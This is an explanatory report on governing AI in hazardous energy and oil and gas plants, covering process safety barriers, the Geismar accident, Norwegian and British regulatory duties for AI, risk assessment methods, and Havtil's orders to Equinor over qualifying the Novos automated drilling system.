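# Governance of AI in Safety-Critical Energy and Oil and Gas Operations

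## How hazardous plants are governed and where AI enters

Oil and gas installations, chemical plants, power stations and electricity grids hold enough flammable material, poison or energy that one wrong action can cause a fire, explosion, blowout or toxic release that kills many people. Engineers call such an event a major accident, and they call the discipline of preventing it process safety. The discipline is decades older than the present wave of AI. Its practitioners assume that people and machines will fail, and ask who should have anticipated the failure.

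Hazardous plants use AI to find patterns in sensor data, draft safety documents, recommend settings to control room operators and, in some places, control valves directly. Governing AI means deciding which jobs each system may do, who oversees it, and who is responsible for the result. Companies and regulators make most of these decisions using existing procedures.

### A vessel that can burst

When a closed steel vessel full of liquid heats up, the liquid expands, and unless some can escape, the pressure rises until the steel ruptures. The usual protection is a relief valve, which opens automatically at a set pressure and lets fluid out.

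On 13 June 2013 a reboiler burst at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. Two workers died and 167 people reported injuries. *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, traces the causes back twelve years. The plant had two reboilers, which used hot water to boil propane for a distillation column. Both were originally open to the column, so the relief valve on top of it protected them too. But the reboilers fouled, and cleaning them meant stopping the column. In 2001 Williams fitted valves that let staff shut off one reboiler while the other ran. With those valves closed, the idle reboiler had no path to any relief valve. On the day of the accident, a supervisor investigating a drop in water flow probably opened the hot-water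 valves to the idle reboiler, which contained liquid propane, and it burst about three minutes later.

A barrier is a measure that prevents an accident or limits its harm. Barriers can be technical (such as a relief valve), operational (an action someone must take) or organisational (people with defined roles and the right expertise). Engineers often show them in a bowtie diagram, with the unwanted event at the knot and the threats and preventive barriers on the left. On the right are the barriers that limit the damage afterwards, such as firefighting or keeping people out of the area.

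Two systems normally control the pressure in a vessel like this. The control system adjusts heat and flow to keep the pressure within its normal operating range. The safety system shuts off the heat or vents the vessel, but only when a reading passes a fixed limit. In its guidance on control systems, HSE (the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator) calls for the two to be independent enough that a shared fault cannot disable both. If both rely on the same pressure gauge and it sticks at a low reading, the control system will keep heating the vessel and the safety system will not step in. Sometimes a person must notice an alarm and act. HSE then treats that person as part of the safety system and typically assumes they will fail one in every ten times they are needed.

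Companies run a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find out which barriers a plant needs. A team goes through the plant drawings and asks how each part could depart from its intended behaviour (too much pressure, no flow, flow the wrong way) and what would follow. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* explains that the method depends on a mixed team because people with different backgrounds spot more problems together. A HAZOP finds hazards but does not estimate how likely they are.

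Williams did three hazard studies after fitting the valves. The 2001 team considered what would happen if someone closed them at the wrong time and recorded the consequence as a minor process upset. The 2006 team saw that the reboilers might lack pressure relief and recommended locking a valve open on each. Staff locked open only the valve on the reboiler in service, and the company marked the recommendation complete. A contractor's engineer warned of the same gap in 2008. The 2011 team read in the company's records that both reboilers had protection, and nobody checked the equipment itself.

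Management of change is meant to stop such problems earlier by requiring competent people to review and approve any alteration to plant, procedures or software before it is made. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* asks for a review of the whole plant, because a change can create a hazard far from where the work was done. Williams began reviewing its new valves in March 2001, when the plant was already running with them, and used a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The reviewers dealt mostly with documents and maintenance, and missed what closing the valves would do to the vessel.

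Companies use technology qualification for equipment without a track record. They set criteria, analyse how the equipment could fail, and test whether it meets the criteria in the conditions where it will work. Norwegian regulations require this for new technology in the petroleum industry. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a study that the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, Havtil, commissioned from the assurance company DNV, gives the best account of how qualification applies to AI. DNV also publishes the qualification guide that Norwegian companies are most likely to use, but its staff acknowledge that the guide is aimed at physical components and offers limited help with software. They add that a model can pass every test in isolation and still make the plant less safe. If AI makes it harder for people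 to notice trouble in time, the company may have to replace a shutdown button with an automatic shutdown, which needs more sensors and more complex logic.

In Britain's offshore industry, the results of this work go into a safety case, a documented argument that the company has identified its major-accident risks and has them under control. The requirement grew out of Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea, as Barrell, then head of HSE's offshore division, described in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). The safety case needs HSE's acceptance, but acceptance is a professional judgement and, according to HSE's guidance on *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, "does not mean that the installation is safe".

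### Who owns the risk

Hazardous industries divide responsibility between the regulator and the operating company in broadly the same way, with some variations. The regulator sets duties, inspects and enforces. The operating company is legally responsible for running the installation and remains responsible for the risk even when the regulator has given an approval. In Norway, the company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Havtil, the regulator, requires the company to set and use these criteria but does not fix the limits.

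Contractors and suppliers provide equipment, software and much of the workforce. Markussen and colleagues note that suppliers can largely choose their own hardware, operating system and development method for control system functions that don't count as safety functions. Contractors can bear the consequences of decisions they had no part in. At Geismar, for example, 164 of the 167 people who reported injuries were contractors.

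The board's job is oversight, which means knowing whether the people who review valve drawings do it properly. Britain's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* put this into law by requiring a corporate major accident prevention policy that covers the officers' continuing responsibility for making sure it works in practice. Fines are a weak substitute for board oversight. After Geismar, the US workplace safety regulator imposed penalties totalling $36,000, while the plant stood idle for 18 months.

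Regulators can write a duty in two ways. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure a company must take, such as fitting a device or repeating a study at set intervals. US law, for example, requires companies like Williams to redo or revalidate their hazard analysis at least every five years. Williams met that schedule, but the vessel still burst. Goal-setting law specifies the result and leaves the method to the company. Norway's rules, for instance, require that a single fault must not lead to unacceptable consequences. The accompanying guidelines cite industry standards that normally satisfy the rule, and a company that uses another method must document that its solution is at least as good.

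Most countries mix goal-setting and prescriptive rules, but the difference matters for AI. A goal-setting duty covers a learned model from the day a company installs it, without any amendment to the rules. But the company then has no specific standard to judge the model against. When Markussen and colleagues surveyed the field in late 2024, they found no standard or guideline written specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry, so each company had to build its own argument for why its use of AI was safe. Compliance with prescriptive rules is easier to check, but the people who drafted them had to know in advance what the equipment would be.

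### Four positions for AI

Markussen and colleagues call planning tools, condition monitoring, advisory systems and control systems "safety-related", along with safety systems themselves, because a mistake in any of them can contribute to a major accident. How directly it contributes depends on the AI's position in the plant.

| Position | What the AI does | Example at the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis away from operations | Supports design, planning or maintenance work | Recommends how often to test the relief valve |
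| Advice to control-room staff | Recommends an action that a person then takes or rejects | Suggests bringing the idle reboiler into service |
| Closed-loop AI within limits | Changes the process without a person approving each action, inside a range that engineers have fixed | Adjusts the flow of hot water |
| Part of a safety function | Helps to detect danger or to bring the process to a safe state | Triggers the shutdown of the heat supply |

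An error in analysis has no immediate effect. If a model wrongly concludes that the relief valve needs testing half as often as before, nobody is hurt until the pressure rises and the valve sticks. That may be years later, and by then few people will connect the two. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use AI predictions to justify less maintenance or longer test intervals, which leaves dangerous faults hidden for longer. Engineers have plenty of time to catch such a mistake but little to prompt them to look for it, as the false "complete" in the Williams records showed.

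When AI only gives advice, a person can catch an error before it affects the plant, but may have only minutes to do so. This safeguard works only if the person can tell good advice from bad, which research on automation gives reason to doubt. People who no longer take part in a decision lose track of the state of the process, tend to assume that the system is right, and are slow to take over when it is wrong. These problems get worse as the system becomes more reliable, because its users get less practice in disagreeing with it. A language model's fluent prose can also make a poor plan sound convincing. Safety standards therefore recommend assuming that a barrier a person must activate reduces risk by a factor of ten at most.

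Closed-loop AI acts without waiting for a person to check its output, so a wrong output can open the hot-water valve at once. The consequences depend on the protection behind the controller. If an independent sensor shuts off the heat whenever the pressure passes a limit, it does so whether the rise came from a bad model, a software bug or a careless operator. This is why Markussen and colleagues expect a lower threshold for using AI in control systems than in safety systems. The industry has never demanded very strict development methods for control software, because it assumes that control will fail from time to time and puts barriers in place for when it does.

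The argument is good, but it depends on the barrier being real and independent. At Geismar it would have failed because the relief valve that everyone counted on had no connection to the vessel. It can also fail in subtler ways. Some dangerous states do not show up in one or two measurements, so a simple trip cannot detect them. Some processes have no safe off state. A floating drilling rig that holds its position with thrusters, for example, cannot simply stop them. A manual override that runs on the same hardware as the AI is not independent of it. A controller that keeps pushing the pressure towards its limit requires the safety system to act more often, which gives that system more chances to fail.

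AI has the fewest safeguards behind it when it is part of a safety function. If it misses a rise in pressure, the only remaining protections may be firefighting and distance from the hazard. The standards for these functions set strict rules for how engineers specify, write and test the software, and a learned model would have great difficulty meeting them. AI would also add little, since the logic of a typical safety function is simple. Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI in safety functions soon, except perhaps as an added trigger where only a person can now start the shutdown. If the AI missed a hazard, that person could still act, but the plant would be as safe as before only if they kept watching as carefully.

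### What companies use now

Nobody has a full count of AI uses in hazardous plants. HSE scientists Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) made the broadest attempt in Britain in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*. They combined examples from HSE staff with an anonymous online survey, which they circulated mainly through LinkedIn between August and November 2024. After they removed 47 entries that were invalid, duplicates or wishes for the future, 247 uses in 14 sectors remained.

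The team then used software to sort the descriptions into categories. A language model turned each description and each category definition into a list of numbers, and the program assigned each description to the category it most resembled. Descriptions that didn't resemble any category closely enough went into "Other".

| Category | Share of the 247 uses |
|---|---|
| Health and safety management (risk assessments, procedures, incident analysis) | 25.9% |
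| Control of plant and equipment | 21.0% |
| Occupational monitoring (cameras, driver fatigue, protective equipment) | 16.2% |
| Maintenance systems | 3.6% |
| Other | about a third |

The sorting was correct for 84 of the 100 sampled descriptions. Most errors occurred when a respondent described several uses at once. Those answers tended to end up in "Other", so the real shares of the named categories are probably somewhat higher.

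The 21% for control covers much more than process plants. The category includes driverless quarry trucks, warehouse forklifts, drones and a device that stops the bin lift on a refuse lorry when a worker is too close. Most of the uses are in construction, logistics and manufacturing. One process plant use, which sets limits on fill levels and monitors for overpressure, is nearly identical to the running example. The survey does not record how many such systems exist or whether they are backed by an independent trip.

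Document writing was the largest use, at about a quarter of all entries. Respondents had language models draft risk assessments and help with HAZOPs. A hazard omitted from a HAZOP may never get a barrier, even though this analysis happens away from operations and is nominally the least risky place to use AI. One respondent who used GPT-4 for safety documents limited it to low-risk tasks and had managers review the output. Others reported that humans approved safety-critical outputs or that conventional safety systems ran in parallel.

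All of this is self-reported by people who chose to answer and whose knowledge of AI varied widely. Some could not say what technology the product they had bought used. Chambers and colleagues say the sample does not represent British industry, and the answers are now two years old. The survey gives a decent picture of the range of uses but is poor evidence of how common any of them is.

The tiny share for maintenance illustrates the problem, because maintenance is the most advanced use of AI at some large energy companies. Equinor (2026), the Norwegian oil and gas producer, monitors more than 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors across its facilities to predict failures. It credits this work with USD 120 million in value since 2020, out of more than USD 330 million from all its industrial uses of AI. Most of that comes from what the company calls "traditional" machine learning on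 operational data, rather than from chatbots or agents. These are the company's own figures, and they measure financial value. A safety engineer would first ask how many failures the models missed and how often their warnings were false, which the figures don't show.

In drilling, AI has moved closer to live operations. Another Norwegian producer, Aker BP, is extending computer vision across its offshore drilling fleet to identify signs of an unstable well, according to World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance technology* (2026). Missing one of these signs has consequences within the same shift, whereas a missed bearing fault might leave weeks to respond.

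### Where learned models strain the old methods

Engineers program a conventional pressure controller with an explicit rule, which a HAZOP team can read to work out what happens when an input is wrong. A learned model has no such rule to read because its behaviour comes from examples. Plants produce a lot of data on normal running and very little on accidents, so the model is likely to be weakest in the rare conditions that matter most for process safety. When the plant moves outside the conditions the model was trained on, the output may still look normal, and an alarm will not necessarily sound.

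Opacity makes this harder to catch. If staff cannot see why a model recommends more heat, they have to judge the recommendation by other means, and investigators face the same difficulty after an accident. Explanations from the software can help, but Markussen and colleagues think that deep knowledge of the process is usually worth far more than knowledge of how the algorithm works. Their view counts against relying on AI to manage with less experienced people.

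Models can also drift, losing accuracy as the plant moves away from the conditions in their training data. As tar built up in the reboiler tubes at Geismar, the same flow of water delivered less heat, so a model trained on clean tubes would have become steadily less accurate without any change to its code. The remedy is to retrain the model, but each update can change how the system behaves, so the staff's sense of when to trust it goes out of date. A review process designed for occasional valve projects must also handle frequent new versions. Some models also give different answers to the same test, which weakens the case for qualifying them once and relying on the result.

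Markussen and colleagues regard AI in many cases as a worse version of a problem that the industry already manages with independent barriers. Engineers cannot test ordinary software exhaustively either, and a program can run for years before an unlucky combination of inputs exposes a fault. The comparison is persuasive for a vessel with its own pressure sensor and automatic shutdown, but much less so where the barrier is a control-room operator whose screens may draw on the same faulty data as the model.

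## How Norway and Britain apply existing safety law to AI

Norway and Britain govern AI at hazardous sites mainly through goal-setting safety law that does not mention AI. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, has worked out in some detail what that law requires of companies that use machine-learning models.

### Havtil's letter, duty by duty

On 21 May 2025 Havtil wrote to the operating companies, rig owners and onshore plants it supervises. The letter, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), lists selected duties from the petroleum regulations, with examples of what each could mean for an AI system. It creates no new duties. Companies had repeatedly asked for guidance, and Havtil's auditors often met decision-makers who knew little about how the law applied to AI.

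| Duty | What a company must do for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Risk reduction | Choose solutions that make the AI less likely to contribute to an accident, and keep reducing the risk throughout the system's life |
| Documentation | Keep records of data, training, testing and validation, even for a purchased system, and make them available to Havtil |
| Barriers | Hold AI in a barrier to the same standards of reliability, robustness and independence as any other equipment |
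| Basis for decisions | Use models that suit the purpose, make their limits visible, and record decisions so that others can follow them up |
| Qualification | Set criteria that match the real conditions of use, and test for failures and accidents as well as normal running |
| Human-machine interface | Show staff clear and correct results, including how uncertain they are, and let staff act on them quickly |
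| Maintenance | Maintain the model and its data, monitor performance, and correct faults and biases |
| Training | Train and drill the people who use the system |

Linn Iren Vestly Bergh, the Havtil adviser who handled the letter, has since described a scenario that shows how much these duties require. It appears in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, Bergh's presentation to other offshore regulators in autumn 2025. In drilling, a kick is an unwanted flow of oil, gas or water from the rock into the well, and a crew that misses one may face a blowout. In the scenario, an AI system detects kicks and carries out a series of commands in response. Its training data contain too few unusual cases, and it fails to recognise the combination of readings that signals a kick.

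Qualification should expose this weakness before the system goes offshore. Havtil wants the criteria to cover hazards and accidents as well as normal operation, so months of tests on routine drilling would not be enough. Overall accuracy would be a poor criterion, because if one test reading in a hundred comes from a kick, a model that never signals a kick is 99% accurate. The company must also test the crew and the system together, since a correct warning does not help a driller who cannot understand it in time.

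If the tests miss the weakness, the duty on barriers should limit the damage. Emergency shutdown, process safety and fire and gas detection systems must each be able to work independently of other systems, and adding AI to one of them does not relax that requirement. The same reasoning applies to well control. If one model controls the response to a kick and is the only means of detecting it, a single misreading defeats both detection and response. The crew would need another way to detect the kick, such as a separate measurement of how much fluid is coming back up the well.

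The duty on decisions requires the company to state its assumptions in a form that someone can check later. One such assumption is that the model has learned from wells like the current one, which may stop being true when the rig moves to a field with different rock. The company must also warn users that training data that are out of date or do not match live operations can lead to wrong results.

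Documentation is hardest for a purchased system. The company has to produce the records for an audit or investigation even when a supplier trained the model, so in practice it has to agree with the supplier on access to them before signing the contract.

Havtil also expects enough competent people on shift to monitor the AI, so a company cannot use the system to justify cutting the crew and then rely on those who remain to catch its mistakes. The people monitoring the AI also need drills. The underlying rule concerns handling disturbances and accidents, so training only in how to operate the system would not satisfy it. The letter also covers protection against cyberattack and the right of employees and their representatives to take part in projects that affect safety.

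### Risk as consequences with uncertainty

Engineers often describe risk as the probability of an accident combined with its severity. In 2015 Norway clarified in its petroleum regulations that risk means the consequences of an activity, with their associated uncertainty. In a conference paper explaining the regulator's thinking, Havtil specialists Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) argue that the narrower definition suits stable, familiar processes in which past incidents are a fair guide to the future. Havtil has tracked warning events such as leaks and well control incidents since 1999, but its staff caution against treating these data as a full measure of risk, because they give too little information about rare catastrophes.

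Suppose a type of shutdown valve has failed in 10 of 1,000 tests over twenty years, and an AI detector has missed 1 of 100 simulated kicks. Both have an estimated failure rate of 1%, which makes them equally reliable on the narrow view but not under the Norwegian definition, because engineers know why valves stick and have seen it happen in service, whereas nobody knows how closely the simulated kicks resemble the next real one.

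The definition only obliges a company to take that difference seriously, but the rule on risk reduction requires a company that does not know enough about the effects of a solution to choose one that reduces the uncertainty. In its letter, Havtil judges that the technology is in many cases neither documented nor reliable enough, and that there is little basis for informed decisions about AI in safety-related systems. It concludes that the precautionary principle must apply. A company therefore cannot defend its system by arguing that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

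Lootz and colleagues consider a transparent model essential when AI supports people's decisions in safety-critical work. A deep neural network may predict better, but the people who are supposed to step in when it fails are less likely to notice the failure.

If an AI system could spot kicks earlier than a tired driller, every year of delay would leave crews with worse protection. The head of a major operating company in Norway said in an interview that the biggest risk with AI is failing to use it. He was talking mostly about commercial winners and losers, but he also wanted AI to monitor safety barriers because he said it could handle thousands of them at once. Havtil accepts that AI can reduce risk, and its rule allows such a system if the company first reduces the uncertainty, for instance by running the AI alongside the crew for a long period without giving it control.

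### What Havtil found in companies

Lootz and colleagues drew on audits, meetings and commissioned studies going back to 2018. They found that many people now building AI for the industry come from outside it and do not know how major offshore accidents develop. Some developers and managers were unaware that they had to qualify new technology before using it. The development teams had no competence requirements for risk assessment and no plans to learn about offshore work. They also had little contact with the companies' own safety specialists, so the two groups seldom discussed how models and wells could fail.

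Managers often told Havtil that their systems would be safe because a person would always be there to intervene. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Elisabeth Lootz, a principal engineer at the regulator, calls this reliance on human monitoring a general finding. The companies had seldom assessed whether people could monitor the systems and intervene. When they did, they tended to study one person using one system, although a driller's cabin or control room contains several people and many systems that affect one another. User representatives sometimes joined projects late or considered only normal operations, and projects often left out employees' elected safety delegates.

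Some suppliers replaced or updated a product without telling the buyer. This undermines management of change, because a company cannot review a change it does not know about. It was also not always clear whether the supplier or the buyer would maintain the model.

Lootz and colleagues also met developers who knew the industry well and were keen to qualify their systems. Some developers thought highly of language models that answer questions using company documents, while others opposed their use in high-risk work because a small change in wording can distort safety-critical information.

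The paper does not give the number of projects examined or how many had each fault. Havtil also chooses its audits according to risk, so weak projects are probably overrepresented. A separate Havtil survey found that operating companies vary in how maturely they oversee AI, manage its risks and follow up suppliers, which is consistent with the mixed audit findings.

Havtil's *AI and risk in Norway's petroleum industry* reported that companies were at an early stage of managing AI risk when the regulator met them in 2023. The letter had not solved the problem nine months later, when Lootz (2026), in the February presentation *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, still listed missing risk assessments, AI systems that nobody had qualified and unclear plans for maintaining models. Nine months is short for an offshore technology project, though, and Havtil is following up with audits of selected projects.

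### Nobody has to report an AI incident

Offshore companies report their near misses, and the companies and Havtil investigate the serious ones. The lessons go into maintenance, procedures and training. Lootz and colleagues say this systematic learning has played a significant part in lowering the overall risk.

Lootz and colleagues found that in 2025 the petroleum industry had no criteria for reporting AI-related incidents. Havtil had received no reports of such incidents and had seen no systematic reporting inside companies. Lootz and colleagues knew of no investigation of an AI incident in the industry in any country.

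An absence of reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. If a model contributed to a missed kick, the company would presumably report a well control incident, but without reporting criteria for AI it might never record the model's part in it. Uncertainty justifies Havtil's precautionary approach, but that uncertainty will shrink very slowly if nobody collects data on incidents involving AI. Even after a system had worked well for years, the company and Havtil would both struggle to show whether it deserved more trust.

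There is little sign of change. Bergh told fellow regulators in autumn 2025 that clear criteria were still lacking. When Lootz described Havtil's current work on AI in February 2026, she mentioned audits, a research partnership, standards and preparation for Norway's planned AI Act, but no reporting scheme. Havtil's *Can artificial intelligence help improve learning from incidents* describes an October 2025 workshop on a different question: whether AI could help companies learn from the incident reports they already have.

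Havtil now asks companies whether their AI systems log errors. This is a necessary first step, because an investigator who cannot reconstruct what the model recommended, or which version was running, will have trouble determining whether it contributed to an accident.

### Britain's test of reasonable practicability

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is also goal-setting law. HSE explains in its 2026 statement on AI that the Act therefore applies to any technology. A company must assess the risk from any AI that affects health and safety, including the risk of cyberattack, and reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable".

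That phrase gets its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and must act unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Norway has a similar test, which requires companies to choose the safest solution unless its cost is significantly disproportionate to the benefit.

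A company whose AI adjusts the flow of hot water to a pressure vessel might have to decide whether to install a second pressure sensor with its own automatic shutdown. The sensor's value depends on how often the AI would push the pressure too high. The company clearly has to buy the sensor if that happens once a year, but the cost of an expensive installation might be grossly disproportionate to the benefit if it happens once in ten thousand years. Engineers can usually take this figure from years of records for conventional equipment. A newly trained model has no such records, so nobody knows the figure and the company cannot apply the legal test, even though the test itself is clear.

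Norway's rule on uncertainty would favour installing the sensor. HSE's statement on AI has no equivalent rule, but a British company that made a suitably pessimistic assumption about the AI would reach the same conclusion.

HSE has begun research that might help. Its statement lists *Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence in Process Safety Applications*, a study of AI in major-accident environments supported by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that researches the risks of AI. HSE presents the study as already done but gives no results. It appears to be the project called SAFEHAZ in the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, which HSE's science centre ran with a partner, Emlyn Square. The institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each a seed grant of up to £200,000. In a version of its statement from the end of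 2025, HSE described its work for the institute as a feasibility study of AI in the supply chain for net-zero technologies. If all three descriptions refer to one project, it was small and exploratory, and is unlikely to settle what evidence a closed-loop controller needs.

For 2026/27, HSE promises new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI. It also plans research into how people in major-hazard industries perform when they hand over some of their thinking to AI, which is directly relevant to Havtil's concern about human monitoring. A public consultation will consider changes to the regulations under which employers report injuries and dangerous occurrences. HSE mentions a digital reporting service when discussing these changes, but not AI incidents. It has also worked with the nuclear and environmental regulators on a trial of AI in nuclear installations. HSE's statement doesn't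 give examples for each duty, as Havtil does, so British companies have less to work from until the guidance appears.

### Adapting the hazard study

In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, HSE scientist Chambers (2025) tried to fill part of the gap by adapting four established methods to AI and testing them on a self-driving vehicle that carries materials around a factory. HSE funded the work, but the views are his own and not HSE policy.

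HAZOP teams use guide words such as "no" and "more" to prompt their questions. Chambers added words for the ways a learned model goes wrong, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". When the team applies "misinterpretation" to the vehicle's sensors, it asks what would happen if the AI mistook a shiny floor for open space. The change is sensible and takes little effort, and a process plant could adopt it right away.

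Chambers's second method scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. A vision system that misreads its surroundings in unusual light scored 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, the highest of his four examples. A deliberate attack on the sensors was more severe but less likely, and scored 10 × 2 × 8 = 160. The third method, a fault tree, traces a collision back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. He added branches for biased training data and drift.

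The fourth, layers of protection analysis, estimates how often an accident will happen. The team starts with the frequency of the initial fault and multiplies it by the chance that each layer of protection fails. Chambers assumed that drift would cause a dangerous navigation error once in ten years, and that four layers stood between the error and a collision.

| Layer | Chance of failure when needed | How independent it is |
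|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own anomaly detection | 1 in 10 | May share the main AI's faults if both learned from similar data |
| A person with a remote override | 1 in 10 | Depends on fatigue and speed of response |
| Separate laser-based collision avoidance | 1 in 100 | A different sensor and algorithm reduce shared faults |
| A hard-wired emergency stop button | 1 in 10 | Needs no AI software, but a person must press it |

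The multiplication gives one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000 years. But this estimate holds only if the layers fail independently. If the anomaly detector was trained on the same data as the navigation AI and has the same blind spot, it adds no protection, and the estimate only just meets the target. If one inattentive person is also responsible for both the remote override and the stop button, those two layers count as one, and the estimate becomes one collision in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target. Chambers warns that engineers cannot assume independence between layers when AI is involved.

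His figures are illustrative, and he left out hardware faults. A factory vehicle can also stop where it is, which many chemical processes cannot do safely. He presents the approach as a first step for simple AI systems and concludes that reassessing risk at fixed intervals, or after a triggering event, can miss risks that change gradually. For a process plant, the hardest input would still be the first one, how often the AI goes wrong.

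### How much evidence is enough

Goal-setting law applied to AI immediately. Lootz and colleagues cite a 2013 review of Norway's goal-setting regulatory system, the Engen report, which found that the system had worked well through large changes in technology. The review recommended keeping mainly functional rules linked to industry standards.

That recommendation gives less support for AI than it seems to, because the petroleum industry had no AI standard to link to when Markussen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024. The regulations refer to DNV's qualification guide, which sorts new technology by how uncertain it is, but a company that knows its model is highly uncertain still does not know how many tests would make it acceptable.

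The letter leaves the same question open. Havtil expects AI-informed decisions to have "the requisite quality" and companies to use "recognised" models, but does not say who must recognise them. A company building the kick detector would want to know how many simulated kicks it must pass, how many it may miss, and how much accuracy it can lose before someone has to take it out of service. In her 2026 presentation, Lootz listed Havtil's questions about AI that predicts equipment failure: whether the data represent the real condition of the equipment, how uncertain the results are, and how easily staff can spot an error. These are good questions, but two competent companies could set very different pass marks and both believe they had complied.

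Technology-neutral safety law also covers AI only for the risks the law already addresses. Markussen and colleagues point out that Havtil's rules protect people and the environment but place no strict requirements on systems that matter only for keeping production going. Norway is the EU's most important gas supplier, so a company could meet all its safety duties while relying on a model whose failure would interrupt deliveries to much of Europe.

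Havtil says its regulations already cover technology without a track record. The company must document that its solution is at least as safe as an established one, qualify it, and take a precautionary approach where nobody has yet established good practice. HSE similarly holds that whoever creates a risk is best placed to manage it. A single pass mark for AI would make little sense, since a model that schedules pump maintenance and one that responds to a kick need very different evidence. Havtil has also said it will consider updating its regulations and referring to new standards as they appear.

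The audit findings partly support the regulators. A developer who has never heard of qualification needs to learn about the existing rule, and a more detailed one would not help. An inspector can tell without an AI standard that a company has done no risk assessment. Havtil showed that it will enforce the general duties when it issued an order to Equinor after an audit that included automated drilling, according to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning*.

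The reply is weaker for a company that has tested its system carefully and wants to know whether it has done enough. It may not find out until an inspector disagrees or something goes wrong. Markussen and colleagues recommended that the industry write joint guidelines for different types of AI, which would supply the missing standard without changing the law. Companies would have to agree on what counts as good evidence, and they currently have no shared record of what has failed.

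## Norwegian orders on automated drilling

The most detailed public record of Norway's qualification rule in practice concerns Novos, which automates work on drilling rigs. Equinor began requiring Novos in its rig contracts in 2018. In 2022 the regulator, Havtil, found that Equinor had not shown that Novos met safety requirements, and ordered the company to do so. In 2025 Havtil learned that the qualification had not progressed since 2022, and issued a second order.

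Much of Novos is conventional automation with no learned model. The case matters for AI because Equinor broke section 9 of Norway's facilities regulations, which covers any new technology, including the AI systems mentioned in Havtil's 2025 letter. Havtil is now auditing how several companies qualify AI, according to PetroTimes' *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí*.

### What automated drilling does

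A drilling crew turns a bit at the end of a pipe while pumps push a heavy fluid called mud down the pipe and back up around it. The mud's pressure keeps oil, gas and water out of the well. If the driller pulls the pipe up too fast, the pressure at the bottom drops and can let those fluids in, which is called a kick. If the pumps start too abruptly, the pressure rises and can crack the rock. The driller controls the pipe and pumps from a cabin, setting the weight on the bit, the rotation speed and the mud flow.

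Automated drilling control takes over parts of this work. Sensors send data to a digital twin, a computer model of the well that is updated as drilling proceeds. Some of the data come from wired drillpipe, which carries measurements up from deep in the well. The twin helps people make decisions and can control equipment. On the Askepott rig, where Havtil examined the system, the main suppliers were NOV and Sekal. NOV's Novos connects the suppliers' applications and provides the screens where the driller uses them.

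Novos works with the rig's own control system and does not replace it. Drilling Contractor's *PV Drilling rolls out NOV automation platform on three rigs* describes Novos as a layer above systems such as Cyberbase, the one on Askepott, and says it coordinates the drilling process according to preset scenarios. NOV's AI optimisation tool, Kaizen, is a separate product in the same family.

The driller now prepares the automatic sequence, watches it run and takes over if it fails. Kristian Teigen, who led Havtil's 2021 and 2022 audits of automated drilling, suggests in *Oppfølging av automatiserte operasjoner* (2024) that in practice companies automate what a machine can handle at a reasonable cost and leave rare and awkward situations to an experienced person. This differs from the common justification that machines will do the dull, dangerous and difficult jobs.

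Havtil (2026) accepts that automation can make drilling safer, and credits it with more consistent planning and execution and faster analysis of more information. Suppliers make stronger claims. In April 2025 Halliburton and Sekal announced what they called the world's first automated on-bottom drilling system, used on an Equinor well off Norway. It steers the bit and controls the rig's equipment in a closed loop, and the suppliers say live models of the rock, fluid and pressure keep it within safe limits. Offshore (2025) reported these claims without figures on kicks or injuries.

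Safety may not be the main reason companies buy automated drilling systems. *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) draws on interviews, carried out for the Norwegian regulator, with 27 professionals about two drilling automation projects. The interviews suggested that efficiency and the appeal of new technology mattered more than safety, although the companies' stated aims were safety, efficiency and keeping people away from danger.

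### Contracts came before the evidence

Havtil, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, audited Equinor and the drilling contractor KCA Deutag in March and April 2022. Its team visited Askepott, which was drilling on the Oseberg field, and held 14 interviews with people on board, at the operations centres and in the safety service. The regulator's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) lists seven breaches of the regulations. One was Equinor's failure to qualify Novos. The other six were KCA Deutag's and concerned the user interface, alarms, risk assessment, the handling of known faults, procedures and training.

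Companies often track qualification with technology readiness levels (TRLs), which grade a technology by how much evidence supports it. The oil industry's usual scale runs from 0, an unproven idea, to 7, equipment with a record in service. Equinor put Novos at level 4, "ready for first use". A technology at this level has passed enough tests to justify trying it in real operations, and that first use is supposed to provide the experience still needed to justify using it widely.

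Equinor's plan for Novos was "multi use of proven technology after completed first use". It counted a factory acceptance test as the first use. That test, in June 2019, checked the software and hardware of the system meant for the Johan Sverdrup field. Equinor also relied on the availability of installation procedures and user manuals. It began rolling Novos out elsewhere before anyone had installed it or drilled with it on Johan Sverdrup.

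Under the plan, Equinor was also to evaluate Novos after the first three mobile rigs had used it in 2019, and only then install it on every rig drilling for the company. It never did the evaluations, and by the time of the audit it had adopted Novos on at least eight facilities.

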